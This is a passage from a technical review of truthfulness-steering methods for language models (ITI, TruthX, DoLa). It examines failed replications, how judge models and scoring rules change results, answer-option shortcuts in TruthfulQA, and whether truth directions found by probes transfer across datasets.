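The defence also needs a limit, or no failed replication could ever count against ITI. A reasonable rule would be to choose the strength on a validation set, with zero as an option, and report the score on separate test questions. The search needs little data, since Li and colleagues used only 81 questions for theirs. If it selected zero, ITI would have no benefit for that model. The validation set still has to be large enough that noise doesn't determine the choice. In another of Zhan and colleagues' tests, steering 50 heads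 instead of 48 lowered MC1 by 2.6 points, which is probably too large a drop to be a real effect of such a small change.

### Two scores for TruthX

TruthX, which edits activations through an auto-encoder, has the best record across model families. *TruthX* reports results for 13 models, each with a separately trained editor, and all 13 improved on both TruthfulQA tracks.

The gains in written answers were uneven. All six models from the LLaMA line gained between 26 and 34 points in True\*Info. Of the other seven, three gained 25 points or more, but the base version of Mistral-7B gained 8, the two Baichuan2 models 6 and 4, and ChatGLM3-6B 2. The LLaMA models therefore account for much of the 20% average improvement. In the multiple-choice track, the smallest gain was 4 points, on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had by far the highest score without steering.

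Two later studies tested TruthX on a 7B Llama-2 model and got very different MC1 scores. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* reports 50.67 and *TruthFlow* reports 31.54.

| Source | Llama-2-7B version | Prompt | Test questions | Strength | MC1 before | MC1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthX* | base | sample answers | 817, in two halves | 4.5 | 31.82 | 49.94 |
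| *TruthX* | chat | sample answers | 817, in two halves | 4.5 | 34.64 | 54.22 |
| *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* | base | six sample answers | 817 | 4.5 | 24.60 | 50.67 |
| *TruthFlow* | chat | instruction to be concise | 409 | not listed | 32.03 | 31.54 |

The choice of base or chat model can't explain the gap, because TruthX gained 18 points on one and 20 on the other in its own paper. The train-test split is also an unlikely cause, since any overlap between the editor's training data and the 409 test questions in *TruthFlow* should have raised the score. Both later studies also define MC1 in the standard way.

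The remaining possible explanations are the prompt and the steering strength. TruthX's improvement on written answers in the *TruthFlow* tests, where it raised True\*Info from 44.6% to 49.5%, suggests that strength is the cause. The TruthX paper uses a strength of only 1.0 for written answers, and using that setting for both tracks might well improve written answers but not multiple choice.

A footnote in *TruthFlow* makes this more plausible. It says the comparison covers only Llama-2-7B because *TruthX* had released nothing for other models. In fact, the *TruthX* repository has editors for all 13 models, but it has a ready-made model with the editor built in, *Llama-2-7B-Chat-TruthX*, only for Llama-2-7B-Chat. *TruthFlow* may have found only this model and used it for both tracks. If the model's built-in strength is the one for written answers, *TruthFlow* measured MC1 at less than a quarter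 of the intended strength.

The difference in results could still come from the prompt. The TruthX repository's evaluation scripts put sample questions and answers before each test question, while the prompt in *TruthFlow* has none. Running the released editor at a strength of 4.5 with both prompts would show whether this explains the difference.

The higher figure also has oddities. The fine-tuning study's baseline is 7 points below the TruthX paper's for the same base model, possibly because the researchers loaded the model at reduced numerical precision. Its score of 50.67 is also exactly what the TruthX paper reports for a different model, Vicuna-7B. This may be a coincidence, but the same table attributes an ITI result to the wrong model, so a copying error is possible. Either way, the score is within a point of the 49.94 that the TruthX group got with the base model.

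Zhan and colleagues repeat the low TruthX score from *TruthFlow*, 31.54 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but list it beside their own unsteered score of 28.52. TruthX therefore appears to gain 3 points in their table, although it lost half a point against the baseline in *TruthFlow*. The mismatch affects TruthFlow's own method more. Its score of 34.23 on Llama-2-13B-Chat was 6 points above the baseline in *TruthFlow* but appears to be 1 point below Zhan and colleagues' baseline.

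### Carrying an editor from one model to another

*TruthX* also includes a rare test of moving a trained intervention between models without refitting. It applies the editor trained on each of 12 models to all the others and measures MC1 on TruthfulQA. The models all have about 7 billion parameters and activations of the same width.

This test transfers one fixed direction in the editor's compressed representation, along with the networks that translate between a model's activations and that representation.

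The editors worked well within a family, improving the score in 17 of the 18 pairings of different models that share a pretraining run. The editor from base Llama-2 added 11 points to Llama-2-Chat and 10 to Vicuna, which are both further-trained versions of that model. The exception was the editor from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which lowered the v0.2 model's score by 4 points.

Across families, 110 of the 114 pairings lowered the score, three left it unchanged and one raised it by 0.6 points. The editor from the first LLaMA lowered Llama-2-Chat's score by 12 points, even though both models come from the same company and have the same number of layers and the same width, so a shared architecture isn't enough for an editor to transfer.

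TruthX concludes that pretraining largely determines the truthful direction and that later fine-tuning changes it little. This is a reasonable reading, and it means a company that fine-tunes Llama-2-Chat could probably reuse the existing editor. The test doesn't show that model families represent truth in fundamentally different ways, because two models could organize the same information in the same way but number its dimensions differently. Aligning the models' activations before transferring the editor would test this possibility.

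Many of the failed pairings scored between 21% and 27%, close to guessing, as one would expect if an editor taken from a different model randomized the recipient's preferences. A few scored far lower. Llama-2-Chat scored 6.2% with the editor from Baichuan2-Chat, lower than the 15.5% it scored when the researchers ran its own editor in reverse. A score that low means the model consistently preferred false answers. It is unclear why an unrelated editor would have this effect.

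### DoLa as a comparison

Researchers have tested DoLa on more model families than ITI, and more systematically. DoLa adds no vector, so its results aren't direct evidence about truth vectors. But the DoLa paper also used the first LLaMA models and reported large gains on TruthfulQA, so it is a useful example of what can happen to such gains on other model families.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually from layer to layer. At each token, it converts the activations of the final layer and of an earlier layer into two sets of word probabilities, $q_L$ and $q_P$. It picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. Then it favors tokens whose probability has grown between the two:

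$$F(x) = \log\frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}, \qquad \hat{p}(x) = \frac{e^{F(x)}}{\sum_w e^{F(w)}}$$

The second formula is a softmax, which turns the raw scores $F$ back into probabilities that add up to one. The method leaves out tokens to which the final layer gives a very low probability.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found that the original evaluation had skipped this last step and treated $F$ as a log-probability. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. True log-probabilities are never positive, but $F$ is positive whenever a token's probability has grown. If every token scores +0.5, a four-token answer gets 2 and a ten-token answer gets 5 only because it is longer. When token scores are negative, summing them favors shorter answers instead.

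Correcting the error did not change DoLa's effect on LLaMA-7B's MC1 score, which still rose from 26% to 32%. On MC2, the correction lowered the score with DoLa from 64% to 52%. The score without DoLa was 41%, so the gain shrank by about half.

Da Silva and colleagues then ran the corrected version on ten models from seven families. They tried four ranges of layers and six values of DoLa's other main setting, and reported the best result for each model. The next table gives the scores in percent, without and with DoLa, on TruthfulQA and the News part of FACTOR.

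| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo-7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama-2-70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
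| Llama-3-70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia improved noticeably on TruthfulQA. These are the best scores from a search over settings, so the losses on Qwen mean that none of the settings tried raised its MC1. In *TruthFlow*, DoLa also lowered MC1 on TruthfulQA for all six chat models, by 2 to 11 points.

Pythia's MC2 score on TruthfulQA rose by 15 points, but its FACTOR score fell by 3, so the improvement did not transfer to FACTOR. LLaMA-7B, the model on which researchers had developed the method, was the only one of the ten that clearly improved on both benchmarks.

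The same search makes poor settings a less likely explanation for DoLa's failures. Poor settings could still explain some of ITI's failures, because nobody has published a comparable search over heads and strengths for ITI on ten models. Da Silva and colleagues propose a more basic cause for DoLa's failures. They tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers and found that both stay low and then rise sharply at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore gives DoLa little to contrast with, whatever the settings.

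## How judge models and scoring rules change the result

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they grade answers. Since 2021, researchers have used several different graders to decide whether written answers are true, and they have computed different scores from the graders' labels. The multiple-choice track uses no grader. These choices affect the apparent size of ITI's effect and sometimes its sign.

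### From the GPT-3 judge to its replacements

Lin and colleagues made the first judge by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human labels for TruthfulQA answers. It agreed with people on 90% to 96% of answers from models left out of its training. A second fine-tuned GPT-3 classified answers as informative or not. Li and colleagues used both models to score ITI's main results.

Neither judge is available any more. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2021 judges ran on Curie, a version of GPT-3. When OpenAI retired Curie, Li and colleagues' public code switched to davinci-002, which OpenAI has also retired. *DISCO* therefore prompts GPT-4o with a few graded examples. *TruthFlow* prompts GPT-4 and gives it the reference answers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) returns to fine-tuning and trains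 two judges from GPT-4.1-nano with the settings Lin and colleagues recommended.

There is less evidence that the replacement judges are accurate. *TruthFlow* says that clear instructions let GPT-4 judge objectively, but it doesn't compare GPT-4's judgments with human labels. Pham and colleagues report their judges' training settings but not their accuracy. The 90% to 96% accuracy figure applies to the 2021 judge and the models of that time, so it provides little evidence of how accurately a different judge scores answers from Llama 3.

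The judge used to measure ITI's original 13-point gain is no longer available to grade new models' answers. But a modern judge could easily regrade LLaMA-7B's original answers, because Li and colleagues print them with and without steering. Using an open-weight judge would prevent the same problem in future, because anyone can download and keep a copy.

### How judge errors affect a gain

Suppose that a share $t$ of a model's answers is really true. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the true answers and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the false ones. The measured share of true answers is then

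$$m = s\,t + f\,(1-t) = f + (s-f)\,t$$

If the judge correctly labels 93% of truthful answers and 93% of false ones, $s$ is 0.93 and $f$ is 0.07, so a real gain of 10 points is measured as 8.6. Errors like these shrink a gain but can't create or reverse one, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for steered and unsteered answers.

Steering can break that condition by changing how answers sound. Suppose 30% of answers are true both before and after steering, but the steered ones sound more careful and the judge now accepts 12% of the false ones. The measured share of true answers rises from 32.8% to 36.3%, a gain of 3.5 points even though the actual share has not changed. Most of ITI's effects on newer models are no larger than that.

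Judge error is a much less plausible explanation for ITI's original gain. In the comparison that used 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B's true share rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. Judge errors alone could produce that rise only if the share of false answers that the judge accepted jumped from 7% to about 32%. Li and colleagues also had people grade LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing which came from the steered model. Compared with these graders, the judge slightly overrated truthfulness and slightly underrated informativeness, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that it favored either version. They don't give figures, so a bias of two or three points remains possible.

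The explanation given for the judge's lack of bias, that ITI does not drastically change the style of the text, is doubtful for some question categories. When asked for the surname of a lesser-known Elon, the unsteered model writes "Elon Musk." and the steered model writes a sentence about Musk's birthplace and career. The judge marks the short answer false and the long one true.

The printed verdicts also include plain mistakes, on both sides:

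- The judge accepted the steered answer "Auckland is the capital of New Zealand", which is wrong.
- It accepted a steered answer saying that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, although the reference answer describes Mozart's opinion of him.
- It accepted two answers, one steered and one not, saying that organ donation is dangerous because the donor could die.
- For a question about a South African university, it accepted "The University of Cape Town is the university in question" from the unsteered model and rejected "The University of Cape Town" from the steered one. The reference answer is a different university.

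The last pair counts as a loss for ITI even though the model gave the same answer twice. Mistakes like this tend to cancel out over 817 questions, but they can matter a lot in a test with 40 questions.

The choice of training questions also adds noise. Over five runs, Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 5 points for ITI's True\*Info (0.0495 in the appendix) and only 0.4 points for its multiple-choice accuracy (0.00435), and they call the results quite stable. The answers they print come from a single run in which 54.5% were true, while their table gives 45.1% for the same kind of split. The two may differ in steering strength, but a nine-point gap is not surprising with this much variation. An average over several runs is more reliable than a single run, especially for written answers.

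### Two graders on the same answers

*TruthFlow* graded every TruthfulQA answer twice, once with GPT-4 and once with BLEURT, a model that measures how similar two texts are. With BLEURT, an answer counts as true if it is closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones. The next table gives the share of answers to the 409 test questions that counted as true under each grader, without and with ITI.

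| Model | BLEURT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Change in questions, BLEURT / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.68 → 48.90 | 49.39 → 48.17 | +5 / −5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 56.23 → 50.12 | 56.23 → 51.59 | −25 / −19 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.34 → 51.83 | 52.32 → 54.52 | +2 / +9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 65.04 → 65.77 | 75.31 → 72.13 | +3 / −13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 61.86 → 60.88 | 71.39 → 67.48 | −4 / −16 |
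| Gemma-2-9B-it | 62.35 → 63.81 | 64.30 → 66.50 | +6 / +9 |

The direction of ITI's effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral v0.2 depends on the grader. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both changes are well within the noise. A net change of five questions reaches two standard errors only if every changed verdict moved in the same direction. On Mistral v0.2, BLEURT's gain of three questions can't reach two standard errors, however the individual verdicts changed. GPT-4's loss of 13 could be real if steering changed no more than about 42 of its verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many changed.

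ITI's effects on these models are small enough for the choice of grader to decide the sign, so the table doesn't show that one grader found a benefit and the other found harm. The sign is more reliable for larger effects. In the paper's 31 comparisons between a method and an unsteered model, the graders agree on the sign in 26, including every case where either recorded a change of more than 3.2 points.

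The graders also give the unsteered models different truthfulness scores. GPT-4's scores are about 10 points higher than BLEURT's for both Mistral models, and at most 2 points higher for the other four. The larger gap for Mistral may be because it phrases correct answers differently from the references. Text similarity also handles negation poorly, since "There are bodies buried in Hoover Dam" and "There are no bodies buried in Hoover Dam" differ by only one word. GPT-4 is probably the better grader here, though only human labels could confirm that.

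The choice of grader can also change which method looks best. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthX scores slightly higher than TruthFlow when graded by BLEURT (58.4% against 58.0%), but TruthFlow scores three points higher when graded by GPT-4.

### Different scores from the same labels

Even with the labels fixed, researchers have to choose what to count. Torop and colleagues tested ITI on 243 questions from the 2025 revision of TruthfulQA. Their version of True\*Info is the share of answers that are both true and informative, and they chose the steering strength that maximized it on a validation set.

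| Model | Steering | True (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) | Product of the two shares (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 80.7 | 65.0 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| | ITI | 73.7 | 92.6 | 67.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | none | 85.2 | 81.5 | 67.5 | 69.4 |
| | ITI | 79.0 | 88.5 | 67.5 | 69.9 |

On Llama 3.1, ITI raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 21 points but lowered the share that were true by 7. Subtracting the first share from the second gives the share that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment", which fell from 34.6% without steering to 6.6% with it. Informative true answers replaced 21 of those 28 points, and false answers replaced the other 7. If the scores are treated as independent, the gain is nearly five standard errors and the loss is just under two, so the loss may be partly noise.

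Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. Someone using the model for trivia would probably accept one extra error for every three additional useful answers, but someone asking about drug doses might not. On Gemma 2 there is no such trade-off, because ITI added 6 points of false answers and no informative true ones.

In the original ITI experiments on LLaMA-7B, by contrast, stronger steering produced more refusals. A tester who selects for informative answers can therefore choose a vector and strength that make the model less cautious, yet call the result truthfulness steering. Torop and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods they tested raised the combined score by making answers more informative.

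Multiplying the two shares, as most studies do, would have given ITI a gain of 15.8 points on Llama 3.1 instead of 21.

Pham and colleagues report a similar split on a much smaller scale. Mean-AcT, a steering method based on mean differences, lowered Gemma-2-2B's share of true answers from 70.0% to 62.5% but raised True\*Info from 38.50% to 40.63%. They tested on about 40 questions, so the results reflect three fewer true answers and four more informative ones, and neither change is distinguishable from noise.

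Scoring only the percentage of true answers can also favor a damaged model. Li and colleagues tried a version of ITI that shifts individual activation values scattered across many heads. With this version, 55.3% of answers were true, ten points more than with ordinary ITI. But only about 71% of its answers were informative, compared with 94% for ordinary ITI, and the model's loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 without steering to 4.01.

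Informativeness labels can also be unreliable. *TruthFlow* includes an example in which GPT-4 marked the answer "Nothing usually happens if you rub an old lamp" as true but uninformative. Many correct TruthfulQA answers take this form. If GPT-4 often marks them as uninformative, True\*Info understates the benefit of a vector that makes a model reject superstitions.

### Why written answers and fixed answers disagree

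The multiple-choice track avoids judges, but it measures something else. Li and colleagues report both tracks for several models, and ITI changed the scores by the following number of percentage points:

| Model and test | True | True\*Info | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, fitted on 5% of questions | +17.5 | +13.0 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA-7B with sample answers in the prompt | +4.0 | +1.9 | 0.0 |
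| LLaMA-7B, fitted on half the questions | +13.5 | +11.8 | +3.1 |
| Alpaca | +33.9 | +32.6 | +4.1 |
| Vicuna | +33.0 | +22.5 | +5.6 |

In the first row, the multiple-choice gain is about two questions out of 817. Fitting on more data raised it to 3.1 points but did not improve the written answers, although the steering strength may also have differed.

In these tests, the model generates text greedily, choosing the most probable token at each step, so a small change in the first token can lead to an entirely different sentence. Multiple-choice scoring instead multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to all the tokens in an answer that someone else wrote.

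In an invented example, a model is asked "What happens if you break a mirror?", and each word counts as one token. The model's two most likely first words are "You", which leads to "You will have seven years of bad luck", and "Nothing", which leads to "Nothing happens". The tester's fixed answers are "Nothing in particular happens" (true) and "Bad luck" (false).

| | Before steering | After steering |
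|---|---|---|
| First word "You" | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| First word "Nothing" | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| First word "Bad" | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "Nothing in particular happens" | 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.019 | 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.023 |
| "Bad luck" | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 | 0.09 × 0.60 = 0.054 |

The written answer changes from false to true because "Nothing" becomes more probable than "You". The multiple-choice result stays wrong because the false answer is still more than twice as probable as the true one. The false answer has two words while the true answer has four, and each extra word multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one.

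With scores adjusted for length, the model passes the question both before and after steering. Before steering, the average probability per word (the geometric mean) is 0.37 for the true answer and 0.24 for the false one. With the same set of probabilities, then, steering corrects the written answer, while the ordinary multiple-choice result stays wrong and the length-adjusted result stays right.

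Steering can also improve the multiple-choice score without changing the text a user sees. Suppose that on another question the model begins with "It" at a probability of 0.50 and goes on to write something false. Steering lowers that probability to 0.45, which is still the highest, so the text stays the same. Meanwhile, the probability of the true fixed answer rises from 0.040 to 0.056 and that of the false one falls from 0.050 to 0.045, so the score improves.

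Answer length can also bias the multiple-choice score when steering merely makes a model worse at predicting text. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's loss on web text by 0.32 per token. If every token in the fixed answers became harder to predict by the same amount, a ten-token answer would lose 1.92 more in log-probability than a four-token one. The short answer's probability relative to the long one's would then rise by a factor of nearly seven. *TruthFlow* sums log-probabilities without adjusting for length, whereas IBM's toolkit divides the sum by the answer's length. Transfer studies should report both versions, particularly on datasets where true and false answers differ in length.

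In a third format, the model sees both options and answers with a letter. When Torop and colleagues tested this format, ITI raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 72.0% to 78.6%. Their own methods steer inside the attention heads. Steering the queries, which determine what a head attends to in the preceding text, brought letter accuracy to 84.4%, but only 65.8% of written answers were true and informative. Steering the values, which carry the information a head passes on, gave 79.0% letter accuracy and 83.1% true and informative answers. They suggest that query steering suits the letter format because the correct answer is already in the prompt for the model to attend to. They fitted separate vectors for the two tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring.

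### Shortcuts in the answer options

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja showed that when a test-taker sees all the options at once in TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice track, they can often find the true answer without seeing the question.

One trick for guessing the correct option is to eliminate any option that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, three of the options for a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" are that it is about smoking weed, about smoking marijuana and about the loss of innocence. The first two mean the same thing, so both can be eliminated. Another trick is to pick the odd one out, such as the option that nothing happens when most of the others describe disasters.

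Turner analyzed 256 questions. Combining the tricks would theoretically give 79.6% accuracy, though Turner says a logical flaw pointed out by Alex Cloud may make this figure slightly too high. A program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks, with the question hidden, reached about 67%. Random guessing would give 22%, and GPT-4 scored 60% at its release.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that the near-duplicate reference answers were meant to help graders recognize different wordings of a written answer. The 2025 revision keeps 791 questions and gives each one true and one false answer, chosen by hand to be similar in format and length where possible. This removes the odd-one-out trick, though Turner notes that later work found ways to game the new version too.

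The benchmark's creators think past results are mostly valid, because models score similarly on the old and new versions. They add that nearly all models do better with two options, which suggests the extra options were not giving useful hints. The similar scores are better evidence. The second argument is weak because random guessing also improves, from 22% to 50%.

The tricks matter less for steering studies than they first appear to, because ITI and most later methods score each option separately by its probability, so the model never sees the options together and can't compare them. A commenter on Turner's post raised a separate issue, saying that many of the labels were bad. One of the benchmark's creators replied that the commenter had pointed to only one disputed question, but accepted that the dataset contains mistakes.

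The wording of the answers is a more serious concern, because it can affect the vector itself. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of surface cues in TruthfulQA, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. True answers are also slightly longer and more hedged. A mean-difference direction includes every average difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. If features combine roughly linearly in the activations, then

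$$\theta \;\propto\; d_{\text{truth}} + \sum_j \left(p_j^{+} - p_j^{-}\right) u_j$$

where $d_{\text{truth}}$ is the part that reflects truth, $u_j$ is the direction for surface feature $j$, and $p_j^{+}$ and $p_j^{-}$ are the shares of true and false answers that have the feature. For an opening negation, the difference is 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19. The vector therefore includes some push towards "no" and "nothing", at least if the model still represents the opening negation at the last token, where ITI reads the activations.

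A push toward denying a question's premise would help on TruthfulQA, where denial is often correct. It would do little for a question like "Who wrote this song?" and could do harm by encouraging the model to deny that anyone wrote it. In the multiple-choice track, it could raise the probability of true answers just because they begin with "No".

Using the revised questions doesn't automatically solve this. Torop and colleagues used the revised set, but they fitted their vectors for written answers on the longer lists of reference answers (1,330 true and 1,548 false, from their training questions) instead of the matched pairs. Their letter-choice vectors are less exposed to the problem because the positive and negative examples contain the same question and the same two options and differ only in the final letter, so an opening negation can't simply show up as a difference between the texts.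 A useful experiment would fit one vector on the old answers and another on the revised matched pairs, then compare them on trivia. If much of the old vector's TruthfulQA gain came from wording, the new one should gain less on TruthfulQA without doing worse on trivia.

HaluEval has a cruder version of the same flaw. Its invented answers are usually longer than the right ones, and Turner and Kurzeja correctly classified 93.3% of the question-answering items using only a 27-character length cutoff. A steering method that shifts probability towards short answers could therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

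### Exact match on trivia questions

Natural Questions and TriviaQA come with short reference answers, so a study can grade written answers without a judge model. The strict rule, exact match, usually ignores capitalization and punctuation. A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. The table applies both rules and a judge model to invented answers to "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?"

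| Answer | Exact match | Contains "Jane Austen" | Judge with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | right | right | right |
| The novel was written by Jane Austen. | wrong | right | right |
| Probably Jane Austen, but I'm not certain. | wrong | right | probably right |
| Either Jane Austen or Charlotte Brontë. | wrong | right | unclear |
| Charlotte Brontë, not Jane Austen. | wrong | right | wrong |
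| An English novelist. | wrong | wrong | unclear |
| I have no comment. | wrong | wrong | probably wrong |

Exact match marks an answer wrong if it contains any extra words, so a vector that makes a model wordier or more hedged will appear to damage its knowledge, and one that shortens answers will appear to improve it. Shorter answers are one possible explanation for the gains that Zhan and colleagues found on MQuAKE and CLUTRR. A looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference answer allows for hedging, but it can also give a model credit for listing several names. A judge model can handle both hedging and lists, but how it scores vague answers depends on its instructions.

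The difference between these rules shows up in ITI's own answers. TruthfulQA includes 46 questions in three "Confusion" categories that resemble trivia, because each asks for a particular name. They describe a lesser-known person, place or thing that shares part of its name with a famous one. Counting the answers that Li and colleagues print gives these totals:

| Grading rule | LLaMA-7B, no steering | LLaMA-7B with ITI |
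|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 judge marks the answer true | 9 of 46 | 19 of 46 |
| Answer contains the reference name | 4 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

ITI more than doubled the number of answers judged true but did not increase the number of correct names. The judgment changed from false to true for 13 answers, and none of them names the right person, place or thing. Three decline to answer, and two stop after the first word of the name ("Jennifer" and "New"). Most of the rest describe the famous namesake, as in "Steve Jobs was the co-founder of Apple and the CEO of NeXT", when the question was about a different Steve.

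Most of these verdicts follow TruthfulQA's rule that an answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. On a trivia benchmark, the same replies would score zero under either matching rule. The count shows that a large gain on TruthfulQA can include no additional correct answers to the questions asked. It doesn't show whether ITI helps or harms recall in general, because the model knew very few of these names.

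Differences in grading can't fully explain why ITI did worse on trivia in *TruthFlow*, because GPT-4 graded TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA with nearly the same instructions. But *TruthFlow* didn't report exact match, and Zhan and colleagues didn't report a judge model's scores on MQuAKE or CLUTRR. Applying all three rules to the saved answers from both studies would show how much of their disagreement comes from grading, without running either model again.

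## Whether a direction fitted on TruthfulQA tracks truth elsewhere

ITI depends on the assumption that the direction separating true from false TruthfulQA answers is related to truth in general. Researchers can test part of that assumption without steering by fitting a probe on TruthfulQA and checking whether it separates true answers from false ones on other datasets.

### Probes trained on TruthfulQA

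Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. As in ITI, they recorded the outputs of attention heads at the last token of a question and its answer. They trained a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, selected the heads whose probes performed best, joined the outputs of those heads into one vector and trained the final probe on it. One version of the final probe used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two classes, and the other used the mean-difference direction, which ITI steers along.

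On held-out TruthfulQA answers, the logistic regression probe was right 82.28% of the time and the mean-difference probe 77.08%. On eight other datasets, they averaged 54.44% and 50.71%, where guessing gives 50%. The next table gives their accuracy on each dataset, along with the accuracy of probes trained on 41 datasets and of asking the model whether an answer is correct.

| Test dataset | Trained on TruthfulQA: logistic | mean difference | Trained on 41 datasets: logistic | mean difference | Asking the model |
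|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.4 | 51.7 | 63.9 | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| TriviaQA | 54.7 | 50.4 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 68.7 |
| SciQ | 51.3 | 49.8 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| XSum (summaries) | 58.1 | 53.1 | 64.0 | 75.8 | 67.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 52.3 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 66.0 |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 62.3 | 50.2 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 53.7 |
| HellaSwag (next events) | 50.0 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 51.9 |
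| CoPA (causes and effects) | 46.5 | 50.0 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 58.5 |

Transfer fails most clearly on SciQ. The model could tell right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time when asked, so it had the relevant knowledge, but the TruthfulQA probes did no better than chance. Natural Questions is a partial exception, since the logistic probe from TruthfulQA came within 4 points of the one trained on 41 datasets. The mean-difference probe, whose direction matters more for ITI, did not come that close.

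Fine-tuning the whole model to judge TruthfulQA answers gave a similar result, 79.5% on TruthfulQA and 56.5% elsewhere. Narrow training data therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the simplicity of a linear probe.

These accuracies may still understate how well the direction transfers. Liu and colleagues' probe classifies an answer as true if $\theta^\top h \ge 0$, where $h$ is the vector of activations and $\theta$ the direction. Suppose that half the answers in a new dataset are true, and that every true answer scores between 3 and 5 and every false one between 1 and 3. The direction ranks the answers perfectly, but the probe classifies them all as true and gets 50% accuracy. The mean-difference probe's score of exactly 50.00% on CoPA is what a probe would get if it gave every answer the same label. Steering uses the direction and ignores the cut-off, so AUC, which measures only ranking,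 would be more relevant here, but Liu and colleagues report only accuracy.

### Training on many datasets

The 41 training datasets, which include TruthfulQA, cover 14 kinds of task, from paraphrase detection to arithmetic. The eight test datasets cover three other kinds. After training on all 41 training datasets, the logistic probe averaged 69.24% on the test datasets and the mean-difference probe averaged 70.47%.

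Liu and colleagues found that the variety of training data mattered far more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose as they added kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. So a probe trained on roughly 410 examples from 41 datasets beat one trained on up to 800 examples from TruthfulQA alone by about 15 points. ITI users, by contrast, have usually had several thousand labelled answers from one source.

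The mean-difference probe did even better on other models, reaching 77.11% on the base version of Mistral-7B and 73.88% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, though the latter was only 1.23 points above the 72.65% from asking the model directly. Liu and colleagues also applied the Llama-2-7B-Chat probes, without retraining, to a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to judge correctness. Accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points, so the direction still worked after the fine-tuning.

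There are two reasons to be careful with the 70% figure. First, Natural Questions and TriviaQA are not fully unseen, since the training collection includes versions of both with the short answers rewritten as sentences. Second, GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers, so a probe could learn the style of GPT-4's false answers. The table allows a rough check of the second problem. The mean-difference probe averages 69.4% on the four datasets where GPT-4 wrote the false answers (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the two summary datasets) and 71.5% on the four that came with their own wrong answers, so GPT-4's style can't be the main thing it learned.

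Liu and colleagues conclude that a universal truthfulness direction may exist. I would conclude only that some signal carries over between tasks, and that TruthfulQA is a poor dataset for finding it.

### One direction or many

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They let the model write its own answers, had a judge model label them, and trained logistic probes on the final tokens. Their seven datasets don't include TruthfulQA. The main results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the results for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are similar.

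Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but mostly failed between those and the biology or mathematics datasets. Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and below 0.5 for most other pairs. Probes tended to transfer better between datasets with more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59. Sparse probes can use only a few of the 3,584 activation values, and for most pairs of tasks, the values they used overlapped by less than 15%.

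Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 have a good deal in common, so calling them "orthogonal" overstates their difference. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

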